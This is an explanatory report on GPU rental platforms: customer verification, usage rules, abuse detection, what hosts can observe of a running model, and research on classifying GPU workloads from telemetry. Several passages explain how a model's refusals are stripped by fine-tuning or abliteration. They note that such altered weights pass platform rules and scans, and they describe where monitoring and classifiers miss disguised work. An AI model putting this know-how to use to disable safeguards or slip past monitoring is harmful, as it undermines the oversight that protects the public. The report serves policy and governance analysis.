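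The *Terms of Service* (2026) of MicroDC, a little-known platform, are more specific. As written, they require both hosts and renters to confirm an email address and phone number, upload a government-issued ID and pass a liveness check.

Some companies reserve stronger checks for suspicious cases. TensorDock's *Terms of Service (TOS)* (2024) allow the GPU marketplace to verify account information before a customer can place an order, and to reject any order it suspects is fraudulent. The hosting company ServerAstra does not require full KYC checks for every customer but may ask for verification when the risk of fraud is high. ServerAstra's *Customer Verification & Crypto Payment Information Policy (KYC, Fraud, Travel Rule)* also warns customers who pay in cryptocurrency that the exchange converting the money may demand details about them to meet its own obligations, in which case ServerAstra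 has to ask for those details.

| Platform | Payment | Name and address | Identity documents from renters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runpod | Card, cryptocurrency, invoice for large sums | May collect both | Possibly before a first cryptocurrency payment |
| Vast.ai | Card, cryptocurrency | May collect both, optional on invoices | None in the sign-up steps |
| Modal | Payment method on file with Stripe | Accurate billing contact required | None in the agreement |
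| TensorDock | Prepayment at the company's discretion | Accurate account details required | May verify details before an order |
| Solidus AI Tech | Ordinary currency or approved cryptocurrency | Accurate account details required | KYC or KYB required |

The largest cloud companies, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, set quotas on how many machines of each type an account may run. A new account's quota for the most powerful GPU machines is often zero. The customer has to request an increase, sometimes with an explanation of the project, and the company can refuse. Someone who wants a single machine with eight H200s may therefore need approval from Amazon but not from Runpod.

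Quota reviewers consider an account's payment history and the customer's stated purpose, mainly to ration scarce machines and avoid unpaid bills. The review is not a KYC check, and a customer can get a quota without showing a passport. It does leave a written explanation that investigators can later compare with what the customer did, and the time it takes gives the company a chance to notice a stolen card. Runpod's spending limit works similarly but starts high enough to run the largest open-weight models.

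### Why hosts face stricter checks

Runpod requires all Community Cloud hosts to complete KYC, and larger providers must also sign a provider agreement and a service level agreement. Vast.ai's page *Turn Idle GPUs Into Revenue* likewise tells new hosts to verify their identity and accept a hosting agreement. Neither company describes a similar requirement for renters who pay by card.

The main reason is that platforms collect money from renters and pay it to hosts. Once a renter's payment has cleared, the platform has little to lose, but a dishonest host can cost it much more. If a host rents their own machine with stolen cards, the platform may pay the host before the cardholders dispute the charges, and then has to refund the cardholders too. Anti-money-laundering rules also require payment companies to identify the people they pay. Runpod uses Stripe Connect to split customers' payments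 with its suppliers, which automates part of the compliance work.

Tax reporting is another reason to verify hosts in the United States. Vast.ai's *Guide to Taxes* explains that American hosts who earned $600 or more in 2023 would receive a tax form, for which the payment company needs a name, an address and a taxpayer number. Hosts paid through the transfer service Wise risked having their payouts suspended if they did not submit their tax information. But Vast.ai provides no tax documents to hosts who live and keep their machines outside the United States, so tax cannot explain why it verifies them too.

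The platform has another reason to check who hosts are, because a host physically controls a machine that strangers will trust with their data and models. Renters benefit from these checks only indirectly. Vast.ai has more information about hosts and renters than they have about each other. SemiAnalysis found that it lets renters track data centers by an ID number but discloses only the provider's country.

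Competition discourages stricter checks on renters. Runpod's product manager Greg Wester told Stripe that "every point of friction in the payment flow is a growth bottleneck" and that users start GPU jobs in under a minute. Uploading a passport would probably take longer than that, and some customers would go elsewhere. A platform loses money when a renter pays with a stolen card, but malware that a renter writes with a model usually harms other people, so the platform has less financial reason to investigate paying customers.

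In its early years, Vast.ai tightened its checks when anonymous users were spending the company's own money. It had been giving new users $20 of free credit. In the fast.ai forum thread *Vast.ai*, it announced that it had replaced this with $2, available only after users had verified an email address and set up billing. Any later increase would depend on how many people were just using the credit to mine cryptocurrency.

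### Preventing misuse and tracing it

Identity checks can prevent misuse by turning away people already known to be dangerous or by deterring people who fear being caught. They cannot reveal what a customer plans to do, so a first-time customer with no record and a genuine passport will pass even if they intend harm.

Checks are more useful for tracing misuse afterwards, but only if something connects the harm to the platform, such as an attack that came from the rented machine's IP address or a suspect's card statement that shows a payment to a GPU platform. If a renter generates a phishing email on a rented machine, downloads it and sends it from somewhere else, nothing in the email shows where it was generated, so the police would not know to ask Runpod for its customer records.

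If a renter uses a stolen card, the customer records point to the victim. Automated screening catches some of these payments. Runpod's *Manage payment cards* warns that the payment processor may temporarily block an account after several failed attempts, which makes it harder to test a list of stolen numbers. If a payment goes through, the cardholder may not notice until days after a four-hour rental has ended. Investigators then have to rely on IP addresses and device records, or find out who stole the card. A KYC check at sign-up would help because the thief would also need the victim's documents.

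Prepaid credit protects a platform from unpaid bills, which removes much of its financial reason to learn who the customer is. It can also let one person pay for GPUs that another rents. Vast.ai lets customers transfer credit to another user whose email address they know. Transfers appear in the transaction history, so an investigator could trace the credit between accounts, but the card would identify only the person who bought it.

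Resellers are a bigger problem because they can hide a user's identity without anyone breaking a rule. Runpod could verify every director of its customer Segmind, an API company, and still not know who sends the prompts. The same applies to companies that resell the machines themselves. dstack sells computing power from other cloud providers for prepaid credit, and a provider that knows only dstack would have to ask dstack who the user is. Customers can also pay through an intermediary, for example by buying Modal's service through Amazon's or Google's marketplace.

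Some platforms restrict resale in their contracts. Modal forbids customers to resell the service or give third parties direct access to it, and TensorDock requires customers to declare that they are not buying for resale or for another entity's use. These clauses make it easier to hold a customer responsible, but a platform has to discover the resale before it can enforce them. A complete ban would also exclude many legitimate businesses. Tracing misuse through a reseller depends on someone requiring the reseller to keep records of its own customers.

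KYC helps least when someone hijacks an account. The real owner may have passed every check, and the records will show the owner's name while the intruder runs the machine. Login security does more to prevent this. Runpod offers multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof besides the password, but leaves it to customers to switch it on. After a hijacking, a login from an unfamiliar device or country may be the only evidence that the owner is innocent. If two people claim the same account, Akash Network reserves the right to decide who owns it, or to suspend it until they agree.

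An owner can also hand over an account willingly. Runpod's terms from March 2026 forbid users from selling or transferring their profiles, according to ConductAtlas' *Provision record*. To notice such a sale, a platform would have to repeat its checks or watch for sudden changes in the account's activity.

Many honest renters also have good reasons to stay private. A journalist may be analyzing leaked documents, a company may be working on an unannounced product, and some people live under governments that would punish them for their research. Stored passport scans are an attractive target for thieves. Universal KYC would require all these people to submit real documents, and the most determined criminals would try to get through with false ones.

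A platform could have a separate company check customers' identity documents and send back only a confirmation. That company would keep the customer's name in case a court requested it. Card payments at Vast.ai already work roughly this way, since Stripe receives the card number and the bank knows the cardholder. Investigators would have to approach two or three companies instead of one, which is slower, but a break-in at the GPU platform would expose much less.

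## What platforms forbid and how they enforce it

Before starting a machine, renters accept a contract that includes acceptable use rules. These rules prohibit activities such as attacking other computers, content such as abuse imagery, and use by certain people, such as residents of sanctioned countries. A platform could also restrict models, for example by forbidding certain weights or versions altered to remove refusals. The usage rules of TensorDock, Fluidstack and Google Cloud contain no such restrictions, and Runpod's clauses on illegal use and content do not mention models.

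### Rules about activity

The rules about activity mainly protect the platform's network and its other customers. TensorDock's *Acceptable Use Policy (AUP)* (2024) forbids spam, phishing, break-ins and denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic. It also forbids open proxies and Tor exit nodes, which could let strangers send traffic that seems to come from the rented machine. Fluidstack, a GPU cloud company registered in England, has a similar list in its *Acceptable Use* and also forbids overloading a GPU until it is physically damaged.

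Both companies ban cryptocurrency mining without written consent, although mining is legal. Mining on eight H200s rented at $42.32 an hour would almost certainly lose money, so a customer who does it may well be using free credit or somebody else's card.

The platforms differ more on malware. Fluidstack forbids customers to create, store or access it. TensorDock makes an exception for software with a legitimate second purpose, but requires written permission for security or malware research. Google Cloud forbids distributing malware. Runpod's clause, which ConductAtlas reproduces, covers viruses that disrupt Runpod's service or other people's use of it. A security company that used a self-hosted model to write test malware that never left the machine would break Fluidstack's rules and need TensorDock's permission, but would probably comply with Google's and Runpod's rules.

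Broad bans also prohibit useful work. GPUhub's *Custom Instance Agreement* (2025), which applies when renters open a machine to the internet, forbids all password cracking and decryption, with no exception for victims decrypting their own files. In 2025 the programmer Yohanes Nugroho used rented GPUs to recover a company's files from the Akira ransomware by trying possible keys until he found the right ones. Sixteen gaming cards could do this in about ten hours.

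### Rules about content and persons

Every platform bans illegal content, and most specifically name child sexual abuse material or harm to minors. Their rules on lawful content differ. TensorDock forbids material that glorifies violence and false information likely to harm the public interest. Neither TensorDock nor Google Cloud bans pornography involving consenting adults, though Google Cloud forbids explicit images of people who did not consent. Fluidstack requires hosted data to meet standards of "accuracy, decency and lawfulness", and judges this at its own discretion, "acting reasonably". Customers are also responsible for data that their own users supply.

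Runpod has the most explicit list of prohibited content. ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories in Service* (2026) reproduces a clause from Runpod's terms of March 24, 2026, that forbids intoxicants, illegal products, alcoholic beverages, games of chance and "pornography or graphic adult content". ConductAtlas took the text from a version it saved in September. The only later change it found was to a postal address, in October.

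Runpod also requires renters to declare that they are not on a US sanctions list and do not live in Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Syria or three Russian-occupied regions of Ukraine, according to ConductAtlas' *Export Controls and Sanctions Compliance*. They also may not act for anyone who does. The clause excludes the government of Venezuela and everyone it employs, which on a literal reading includes a teacher at a state school in Caracas. Russia and China are not on the list of embargoed countries, so a renter in Beijing who is not on a sanctions list can truthfully make the declaration. The declaration alone would not stop a renter in Tehran who lied.

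The table compares the main restrictions. Runpod sells its serverless service under the same terms as its ordinary rentals.

| Platform | Activity | Content | Persons | Particular models or altered weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runpod's terms, from ConductAtlas | Illegal use, viruses that disrupt the service | Unlawful material, pornography, games of chance, alcohol, drugs | Sanctioned people and places, customers it has suspended | No rule in these clauses |
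| TensorDock | Attacks, spam, scraping; mining and security research without permission | Abuse imagery, non-consensual sexual images, glorified violence, harmful falsehoods | People who conceal or misstate their identity | No rule |
| Fluidstack | Attacks, spam, malware, resale; mining without permission | Anything below its standards of accuracy, decency and lawfulness | No rule in its usage policy | No rule |
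| Google Cloud | Illegal activity, spam, spreading malware, probing its services | Abuse material, non-consensual explicit images, defamation | No rule in its usage policy | No rule |
| GPUhub, for services open to the internet | Cryptocurrency, password cracking, VPNs for cross-border business | AI-generated pornographic, violent or illegal material | Anyone who has not passed a real-name check | No rule |

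Vast.ai and Modal also bind renters by contract. Modal bans resale, and Fluidstack similarly forbids customers to host or rent out the service for third parties. Read strictly, Fluidstack's rule would exclude an API company such as Segmind, although a large customer could presumably negotiate different terms.

### Why the rules ignore models

Removing a model's refusals takes little effort compared with training it. A renter can fine-tune the model on a few hundred examples of compliant answers, or use a method called abliteration, which edits the weights so the model can no longer produce a pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals. The edited model is an ordinary file about the same size as the original.

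Google Cloud comes closest to addressing this. It bans testing or reverse-engineering its services "to evade filtering capabilities", but that rule protects Google's own services. A DeepSeek model's refusal behavior on a rented machine is part of the customer's model file, and nothing in the clause suggests that Google wants to protect it.

A model's license may restrict its use even where the platform's rules do not. DeepSeek published R1 under the MIT license, which lets people modify and use the work for any purpose, so a renter who strips R1's refusals breaks neither the license nor any of the rules in the table. But Meta's Llama licenses include a list of forbidden uses. Someone who used a Llama model in one of these ways might lose the right to use the weights, and so break a platform's ban on infringing intellectual property. Using stolen weights might break the same ban. Whether copyright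 protects weights is still unsettled, so a platform that received an infringement complaint would face a difficult legal question.

There are practical reasons to ban conduct rather than particular models. A list of forbidden weights would be easy to evade, since any small change produces a different file, and many altered models are harmless. A rule against removing refusals would have to exempt people who fine-tune a medical model to answer questions about overdoses. Rules about conduct avoid these problems because they apply to fraudsters whichever model they use.

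### How Runpod's content rule applies to private outputs

Runpod seems to have written its list with public websites in mind. The list includes alcohol and games of chance, which people sell or advertise and which payment companies often treat as restricted businesses. Taken literally, it would forbid a wine merchant's chatbot or a program that learns poker, though Runpod probably doesn't want to turn those customers away.

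The clause covers "Content submitted to the Service". On a narrow reading, customers submit something only when they post it on Runpod's website or upload it to a public area. A story that a model writes on a rented machine is then outside the clause, because the renter sent only a prompt. On a broad reading, the rented machine is part of the service, and the clause covers everything the renter puts on its disk, including prompts, training examples and saved stories. ConductAtlas also records a ban on using "the Site" for illegal or unauthorized purposes, but it is similarly unclear whether the site includes the machines. The position on unlawful content is clearer, since ConductAtlas' *User Content Must Not Violate Applicable Law* describes a separate clause on it.

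The narrow reading seems more natural, and US courts often interpret unclear standard contracts against the company that wrote them. But according to ConductAtlas, Runpod's terms send disputes to individual arbitration unless the customer opts out in writing within 30 days, and they limit Runpod's liability to $100 or the customer's last six months of payments, whichever is less. A renter whose account Runpod closed over a few erotic stories would have little reason to litigate, so in practice Runpod decides what the clause means.

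### Two test cases

A researcher who wants to know how dangerous R1 becomes without its refusals might edit the weights to remove them, rent eight H200s for an evening, ask the model several hundred harmful questions and grade the answers. None of the platforms forbids the edited model, so any problem with their rules would come from the questions.

If some of them ask for malware, Fluidstack's ban on creating it applies even though the code never runs. TensorDock's rule on security research probably applies too, and she should get written permission first. Google Cloud's rules don't restrict her as long as she does not pass dangerous material on. Runpod's content clause covers questions about making illegal drugs only if it is read broadly. GPUhub says its service is for research but forbids generating violent content through a service open to the internet, which she could avoid by working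 from the command line.

The second case is a novelist who uses a self-hosted model to write explicit scenes about adults and shows them to nobody. TensorDock and Google Cloud have no rule against this. Fluidstack could object on grounds of decency, but it would have to act reasonably, and private fiction probably would not be good grounds in a country where it is legal. Runpod's rule forbids the scenes if its list covers private outputs. GPUhub's ban expressly includes text, and it applies if the novelist opens the machine's web port to use a chat page in a browser.

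The novelist would have to be careful with characters who are minors. TensorDock bans any unlawful data that "relates to" the sexual exploitation of minors, which is broad enough to include fiction where such fiction is illegal. The law differs between countries, and the renter, the platform and the machine may each be in a different one.

The platform is unlikely to contact either of them. They attack nobody, pay their bills and keep their results private, so outsiders have nothing to report.

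### How a breach comes to light

Most of the ways a platform learns of abuse begin with someone outside it. Suppose a rented machine tries thousands of passwords on a company's server. The company can find the attacker's IP address in its log, then use a public register to look up which organization holds that address and where to send complaints. Akamai, a cloud company that took over the hosting company Linode, has online forms for reporting spam, malware, phishing and copyright infringement, as well as a *Login Attack* form for repeated break-in attempts. Akamai may pass the report on to the customer it concerns, which helps an innocent customer find an intruder but also warns a guilty one.

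Complaints pass through more parties on a GPU marketplace. The IP address may belong to the host's internet provider, which contacts the host, who then has to contact the platform. Several renters can share a machine and its address, so the platform also needs the exact time and preferably the port number, which identifies a connection on the machine. A four-hour rental may end long before the platform receives this information.

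Platforms have a financial reason to respond to abuse complaints, because other networks block IP addresses with a bad reputation. Advin Servers (2026), a small hosting company that does not specialize in GPUs, leases its addresses from providers that require it to act on abuse within a set time. It gives customers 24 hours to answer a complaint before suspending the server.

Copyright notices work in a similar way. US law protects a platform from liability for its customers' infringement if it acts on proper notices from copyright owners. According to ConductAtlas' *DMCA Compliance and Content Disabling*, Runpod's customers agree that the company may enter storage they control to cut off public access to a file. Runpod can do this after a notice, or on its own initiative if it learns of facts that indicate infringement. Customers must also disable the material themselves as soon as Runpod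 forwards a notice. Copyright owners can usually complain only about files they can find, so notices work far better against public download sites than against private collections.

A platform learns of payment fraud from a bank, when a cardholder disputes a charge. This is probably the most dependable way for a platform to find out about a violation, because it doesn't need to know what the renter ran and it loses money if it ignores the problem.

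Police may also contact the platform first, after finding its name in a suspect's bank records or tracing an address. Vast.ai may then raise or waive any legal objection to handing over data, so a renter cannot count on it to contest a request in court.

The remaining way for a platform to detect misuse is through its own technical records. Runpod's *Data Processing Agreement*, which business customers can sign, allows the company to use logs, metadata and other automatic measurements to investigate fraud, spam and unlawful use. TensorDock may throttle or suspend customers who use far more bandwidth than others. Such data can reveal a spam campaign or a cryptocurrency-mining program. It is much less useful against a fraudster who uses a language model to write letters, because the machine behaves as it would for an honest user.

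### What happens to the renter

A platform can first disable the offending material without closing the account, as Runpod does with files. It can then suspend the account and later terminate it. TensorDock may take any of these steps on suspicion alone, and even if the violation was accidental or committed by an intruder. It may also intercept a customer's traffic. Customers can appeal to TensorDock's staff, and the company may restore an account once the customer has fixed the problem.

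Customers who serve other people, such as API companies on rented GPUs, can police their users to reduce the risk of losing their whole service because of one abusive user. Akamai (2026) may end a service after one serious violation, but it considers whether the customer has processes for preventing and removing prohibited content.

Runpod bars customers whose accounts it has suspended or terminated from opening new ones in their own name, a false name or anyone else's, according to ConductAtlas' *Ban on Re-Registration After Termination* (2026). The rule gives Runpod clear grounds to close a new account without proving fresh misconduct, but Runpod must first recognize the person. A reused card or device may identify them, but someone with a new email address and another person's card is harder to spot. The ban also does not apply at other platforms such as Vast.ai.

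These contracts usually let platforms decide whether to report violations to the authorities. TensorDock may report suspected violations to the police or third parties, but its terms explicitly exempt it from any obligation to investigate or act. For example, it could close an account over a phishing campaign without telling anyone. The law may still require platforms to report certain crimes.

### GPUhub's monitoring

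GPUhub, whose name has the ending of a Singapore company, is stricter. Its rules on VPNs, real names and "social order" resemble Chinese internet regulation. Renters can open one port, number 6006, to reach a program on their machine from the internet through a web address GPUhub gives them. They must first pass a real-name check and promise to use the feature only for research and not to share the link with anyone.

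GPUhub commits to monitoring the content that these services expose and to cooperating with regulators who monitor it. If it finds anything illegal or against the rules, it suspends the account immediately. It may report suspected crimes to the police and hand over data. It can also suspend a renter for refusing an inspection, and the renter keeps paying while the service is down.

GPUhub's monitoring clause covers the open port. A model used only through the command line exposes no web page for GPUhub to examine, so the company is much more likely to find someone who runs a public image generator than someone who makes the same images alone. The rule can also affect harmless users, since a chat page that the novelist opens for personal use is on the same port.

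In its *Anti Mining Agreement* (2025), GPUhub reserves the right to monitor patterns of resource use for signs of mining. If it suspects mining, it suspends the service first, then notifies the renter within 24 hours and asks for an explanation. The penalty equals everything the renter spent on that machine, in addition to the rent. GPUhub also forbids any software "capable of mining", which could describe almost any programming tool. A long training job keeps a GPU about as busy as mining does, so GPUhub could plausibly interrupt an honest researcher's job.

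Runpod and TensorDock reserve some powers similar to GPUhub's, but neither promises to examine anything. GPUhub does, so a renter can expect it to act, but cannot tell from the contract how often it checks or how many accounts it has closed.

### Documented misuse

Few cases on public record show that someone used a rented GPU for crime, and even fewer involve a large language model. The clearest ones concern the theft of computing power. In 2024, US prosecutors charged Charles Parks of Nebraska with defrauding two large cloud companies of about $3.5 million in services. He had opened accounts in 2021 under several names and companies and mined nearly $1 million in cryptocurrency, including Ether, which people then mined mainly on GPUs. When the companies asked about suspicious usage and unpaid bills, he put them off. He later pleaded guilty to wire fraud. The miners who used up Vast.ai's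 free credit caused a similar problem on a smaller scale, which Vast.ai also noticed because it was paying for their usage.

Most cases involving abusive content come from services other than GPU rental. In 2024 the security company Permiso exposed an Amazon access key to see what thieves would do with it. They used it to run a sexual chat service on models that Amazon hosted, and sent more than 75,000 requests in two days, some of them about child sexual abuse. Permiso could read the requests because it had turned on logging for the hosted API beforehand, whereas on a rented machine the renter would have controlled the logs.

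The same year, prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man with producing obscene images of minors using Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model. Instagram had reported his account after he shared such images there, and investigators found evidence of the model on his laptop. He did not need a rented machine. As in this case, detection tends to happen when people share images rather than when they generate them.

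It is hard to tell what type of machine ran the AI used in a cyberattack. An attacker could use a cheap open model through a hosted API, on a rented GPU or, if the model is small, at home. They could also buy access to somebody else's API account.

The victim of an attack usually cannot tell where the attacker's model ran. Even proof that the attacker used an open model would therefore be weak evidence that it ran on Runpod or Vast.ai.

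The small number of cases is also weak evidence that misuse is rare. The known cases were discovered because someone lost money, set a trap or saw the results, and private use of a rented model may involve none of these. Evidence on the machine disappears quickly. In *Our Commitment to Security and Compliance*, Vast.ai promises to destroy data as soon as a renter deletes a machine, which protects honest customers but also removes the prompts and outputs an investigator would want. Billing records may survive, but they show only that an account rented certain GPUs at certain times.

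Even when a platform catches someone, the public may never learn of it, because a suspension produces no court record and prosecutors who charge a fraud don't have to prove which computer generated the emails. Criminals may also have little use for a machine that costs $42 an hour when an API or a smaller model is good enough, so there may be few cases to find.

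## What platforms can see of the model being run

Whether a GPU platform can see what a renter is running may be a question about access, permission or practice. Access is what someone could observe with the equipment and passwords they already have, permission is what the contract lets them look at, and practice is what anyone ordinarily looks at. The answers often differ. For example, the owner of a rented machine has access to every prompt on it, Runpod's rules have forbidden hosts to read them, and a renter cannot find out what a particular host does in practice. Privacy assurances usually concern permission or practice, but readers easily take them to mean that nobody has access.

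### What each technical layer reveals

The table shows who has access when somebody rents an ordinary machine and runs a model on it. "Host" includes the data centers behind Runpod's Secure Cloud. Other renters have no column because they normally can't access any of this.

| Layer | Platform | Host | Large model running? | Which family? | Altered copy? | Questions asked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
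| Billing records | Yes | For its own machine | Likely | No | No | No |
| Container name and start command | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often | If the name mentions it | No |
| Downloads | Sometimes the volume | Source and volume | Yes | Narrows it down | No | No |
| Files on storage | Probably | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with effort | Only saved chats |
| GPU load, memory and power | Yes | Yes | Yes | Weak evidence | No | Only their timing |
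| Network traffic while serving | If it uses the platform's proxy | Addresses, timing, volume | Weak evidence | No | No | Only at the proxy |
| Contents of memory | With administrator rights on the machine | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with effort | Yes |

A platform has to record the GPU type, the number of GPUs and the hours to charge for them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a study of how cloud companies could help enforce AI rules, describes this information as very hard or impossible for customers to falsify. The type and number of GPUs limit how large the model can be and hint at the purpose, since few people pay $42.32 an hour for eight H200s unless they need the 1,128 GB of memory. But the renter could be using them to train a video model or simulate proteins. Vast.ai also bills for data transfer, which narrows down the possible uses a little. Runpod doesn't,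 but its renters choose and pay for a disk large enough to hold the weights.

Platforms can often learn much more from the container's settings. Runpod runs Docker, the program that starts containers, on the renter's behalf, so it receives the name of the container image and any start command the renter enters. The host can read the same settings from Docker on its own machine. An image that contains vLLM is almost always used to run a language model, and the start command usually includes the model's name on Hugging Face. People who publish altered models often put "abliterated" or "uncensored" in the name, so the command can also show that the model has been altered. A renter who starts a general-purpose template and types the commands later leaves no such command in the platform's settings.

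Encryption hides the model's name during the download, but not the servers it comes from or the amount of data, which helps identify the model. DeepSeek-R1's files total about 690 GB, including the add-on module, and few other models are that size. However, DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek developed into R1, is exactly as large, and Mistral Large 3 at 8 bits is within a few percent. Removing a model's refusals doesn't change its size. Hugging Face can tell more from the download than the host can, because it knows which files the machine requested and, if the renter logged in, which account they used.

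Someone who can open the renter's disk can identify the model with near certainty. The weights come with a small configuration file that names the architecture, and fine-tuning normally leaves this file unchanged. To check whether the weights have been altered, the person can compare each weight file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one number in the file does, with the hash displayed on Hugging Face. A match proves that the file is the published one, but a mismatch proves little, because quantizing the model or converting it to another format also changes the hash. A quicker way to learn whether the model's refusals have been removed would be to run it and send a request that the original would refuse.

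NVIDIA's driver keeps counters of each GPU's load, memory use, temperature and power draw, which the host can read without entering the container. According to Runpod's *AI model monitoring and debugging guide*, the company sets up NVIDIA's monitoring software in advance on linked machines, and the software sends such readings every five seconds to a dashboard that the renter can open. The readings are most informative at the start, while the model loads. R1's weights fill about 84 GB on each of eight GPUs, and then a serving program such as vLLM reserves most of the remaining memory for its cache. After that, the memory reading is nearly the same for any large model.

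The counters also show when the model is answering a question. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles for Whole-Facility Data Center* (2026) describes earlier measurements in cloud data centers that found distinct phases in the power draw, one while the model processes the prompt and another while it generates the answer. A single user pauses between questions, so someone watching the counters could tell when each question arrived and roughly how long the answer took, but not what the question or answer was about.

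How much a platform can learn from network traffic depends on how the renter connects. An SSH connection, the usual way to reach a remote command line, can encrypt everything between the renter's computer and the container. The host then sees the traffic's addresses, timing and volume. The volume is tiny. A model writing 40 tokens per second continuously for four hours would produce 576,000 tokens, or about 2.3 MB of plain text, while the initial download of the model would be 300,000 times as large. Renters can also open a chat page through Runpod's web proxy, which involves the network company Cloudflare. Such a proxy normally decrypts each request before forwarding it, so the companies that operate it have access to the prompts as they pass through.

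While the model runs, the weights, prompts and answers are all in memory in readable form. Anyone with administrator rights over the host's operating system can copy that memory or, more simply, open a command line inside the container. Runpod also logs everything that a container prints, and some serving programs can be set to print each request in full. A renter who turns that setting on to fix a problem may send every prompt to Runpod's logs without noticing.

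### Why serverless services see more

On a rented machine, the platform mostly has to infer which model is running. But serverless customers often name the model, for example when they ask Runpod's Model Store for a copy from Hugging Face.

Runpod's service also queues each prompt, returns the answer, and records each job's status, running time and delay before starting. The prompts and answers therefore pass through Runpod's systems, even if no employee reads them. Customers could encrypt the text inside their own programs, but Runpod would still know how many requests they sent and when.

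Some services also examine the model files. Hugging Face's *Inference Endpoints (dedicated) documentation* describes automatic scans of model repositories for malware and for pickle, a Python file format that can run hidden code when opened. Removing a model's refusals adds no malicious code, so the modified model would pass these scans.

### Container isolation protects renters from each other

A container is a group of ordinary programs that the operating system isolates from the rest of the machine. Each container has its own list of running programs, files and network connections, and the system limits how much memory and processor time it can use. Vast.ai also runs containers without special privileges, so a renter who is the administrator inside a container has no administrator powers outside it. Renters on the same machine normally cannot read each other's files.

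The machine's operating system enforces these limits, and the host controls the operating system. Team Vast's *Running Private AI Models Without the Risk of Data Exposure* (2025) describes the container as separate from the host system, but this is accurate only from the renter's side, because the host can see inside the container. Renters can learn very little about the host. Nanos, Nishball and Patel found in *Runpod* that the container design even prevents renters from running proper health checks on the underlying machine.

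Isolation between renters is also imperfect. *PAGE404* (2026) describes a side channel, an indirect leak through timing, that let researchers estimate the length of prompts to a small model. Runpod reserves each GPU for one customer at a time, but a machine usually has four to eight GPUs and can hold several customers. A customer who rents all eight GPUs on a machine shares it with no other renters, so the only others with direct access are the host and any Runpod staff with administrator rights.

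### What Runpod and Vast.ai say about looking

Runpod's *Keeping Data Secure* states that on Secure Cloud the company "does not actively monitor workloads" and does not look at customers' data. Both statements describe what Runpod does rather than what it is able to see. Runpod could still collect automatic counters and logs, or inspect a workload after a complaint, without "actively" monitoring. The document makes no similar statement about Community Cloud.

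Runpod's contract lets it collect a good deal of data automatically. It can use logs and other technical data to improve its products and investigate misuse, and it can disclose them for its own business purposes. The protections for personal data in its data processing agreement do not apply to this technical data. A prompt would not normally count as technical data, but the agreement does not specify how prompts in log files are treated.

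The rule for hosts has been stricter. An old copy of Runpod's *FAQ* says the terms of service forbid hosts from inspecting renters' data or usage patterns in any way. That copy dates from when Runpod still billed by the minute, so the wording may have changed. Wyse's *Runpod review* reports that the company's compliance documentation still tells hosts not to inspect customer data, which is second-hand evidence that the rule survives. The rule doesn't remove hosts' access to the data. If a host broke it, the renter would probably have little recourse against Runpod, whose terms disclaim responsibility "for the actions of Hosts", according to ConductAtlas' *Runpod No Responsibility for Community Cloud Hosts*.

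The terms also make Runpod responsible for protecting the infrastructure and renters responsible for protecting their data "both at rest and in transit", meaning on disks and on the network. The clause, reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Shared Responsibility Model for Data Security*, does not mention data in use, such as prompts the model is processing.

Vast.ai is more open about the risk from hosts. It tells renters that protection varies significantly, from the best data centers, which have extensive security, to individual hosts, who may have less formal arrangements. For sensitive work, it recommends filtering for Secure Cloud providers, encrypting stored data and keeping passwords off the machine. It also says that Secure Cloud providers sign data processing agreements, undergo regular audits and have their identities on file with Vast.ai. A renter whose data leaked would at least have a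 known company to pursue, but that company's administrators have the same technical access as any other host.

Encrypting stored data gives renters limited protection from the host. Runpod encrypts everything on its disks by default, which protects the data if a disk is stolen. But the running machine needs the key to read the disk, and Runpod's agreement attributes this encryption to Amazon and the data centers, so the renter doesn't hold the key. Renters who encrypt files themselves keep the key until they run the model. They then have to decrypt the weights into memory, where the host can read them.

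Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial compute providers, large and small, between October 2023 and February 2024. The providers often collected technical measurements from their machines to understand customers' workloads and improve the service. The study found that, by design, providers do not normally collect customers' code and data and typically cannot inspect them. This describes a well-run cloud company and may not hold for a marketplace host who manages the machine alone. Among the platforms covered here, GPUhub is an exception because it commits to monitoring what renters expose to the internet.

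### Workload classification

A platform that collects measurements without opening the container can try to infer what kind of job is running from signals such as power draw, memory use and network traffic. This is called workload classification. Most recent research on it is intended to help verify possible future agreements restricting the training of very powerful models, rather than to help platforms detect misuse. It therefore concentrates on distinguishing training from inference, which is the use of a finished model.

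Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded nine of NVIDIA's counters once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200. The runs included training, scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining and inference with many language models, among them DeepSeek-V3 and R1. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, classified 30-second stretches from runs it had not seen. It correctly separated training from everything else 98.2% of the time. On ordinary workloads, accuracy stayed above 99% when the researchers tested a type of GPU left out of the classifier's training data. Accuracy was much lower for some kinds of deliberately disguised training.

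Training and inference look different because training has extra steps. During inference, the model only calculates forward from the input to an answer. During training, it also calculates backward to find how each weight should change, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward calculation, and then updates the weights. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that the update is the most recognizable part. It depends mainly on memory speed, so the processor is less active and the power draw dips briefly.

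Gargiulo and Kulp tested whether a GPU's workload can be identified from outside, using a probe clamped around the power cable of a single H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open-weight models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. The models had 4 to 21 billion parameters, so the result does not directly cover a model of R1's size spread over eight GPUs.

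They used a probe because the machine operator controls the software that reads the built-in counters, so a dishonest operator could report false values. This matters less when a platform is checking a renter, because a renter confined to a container can change the workload but not the readings that the host's operating system takes. On a marketplace, the platform would still have to trust the host to report those readings honestly.

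*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a way to check whether a GPU is doing the work its customer declared. The verifier records the GPU's electrical current during the declared work, and a program later flags any current that looks different. In a test with 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200, the program detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. When Kimpson left idle time out of the reference recordings, the alarm was on during 99.97% of idle time. The test used one small model, with 168 million parameters. If renters switched models several times in an evening, a platform would need new recordings each time or get constant false alarms.

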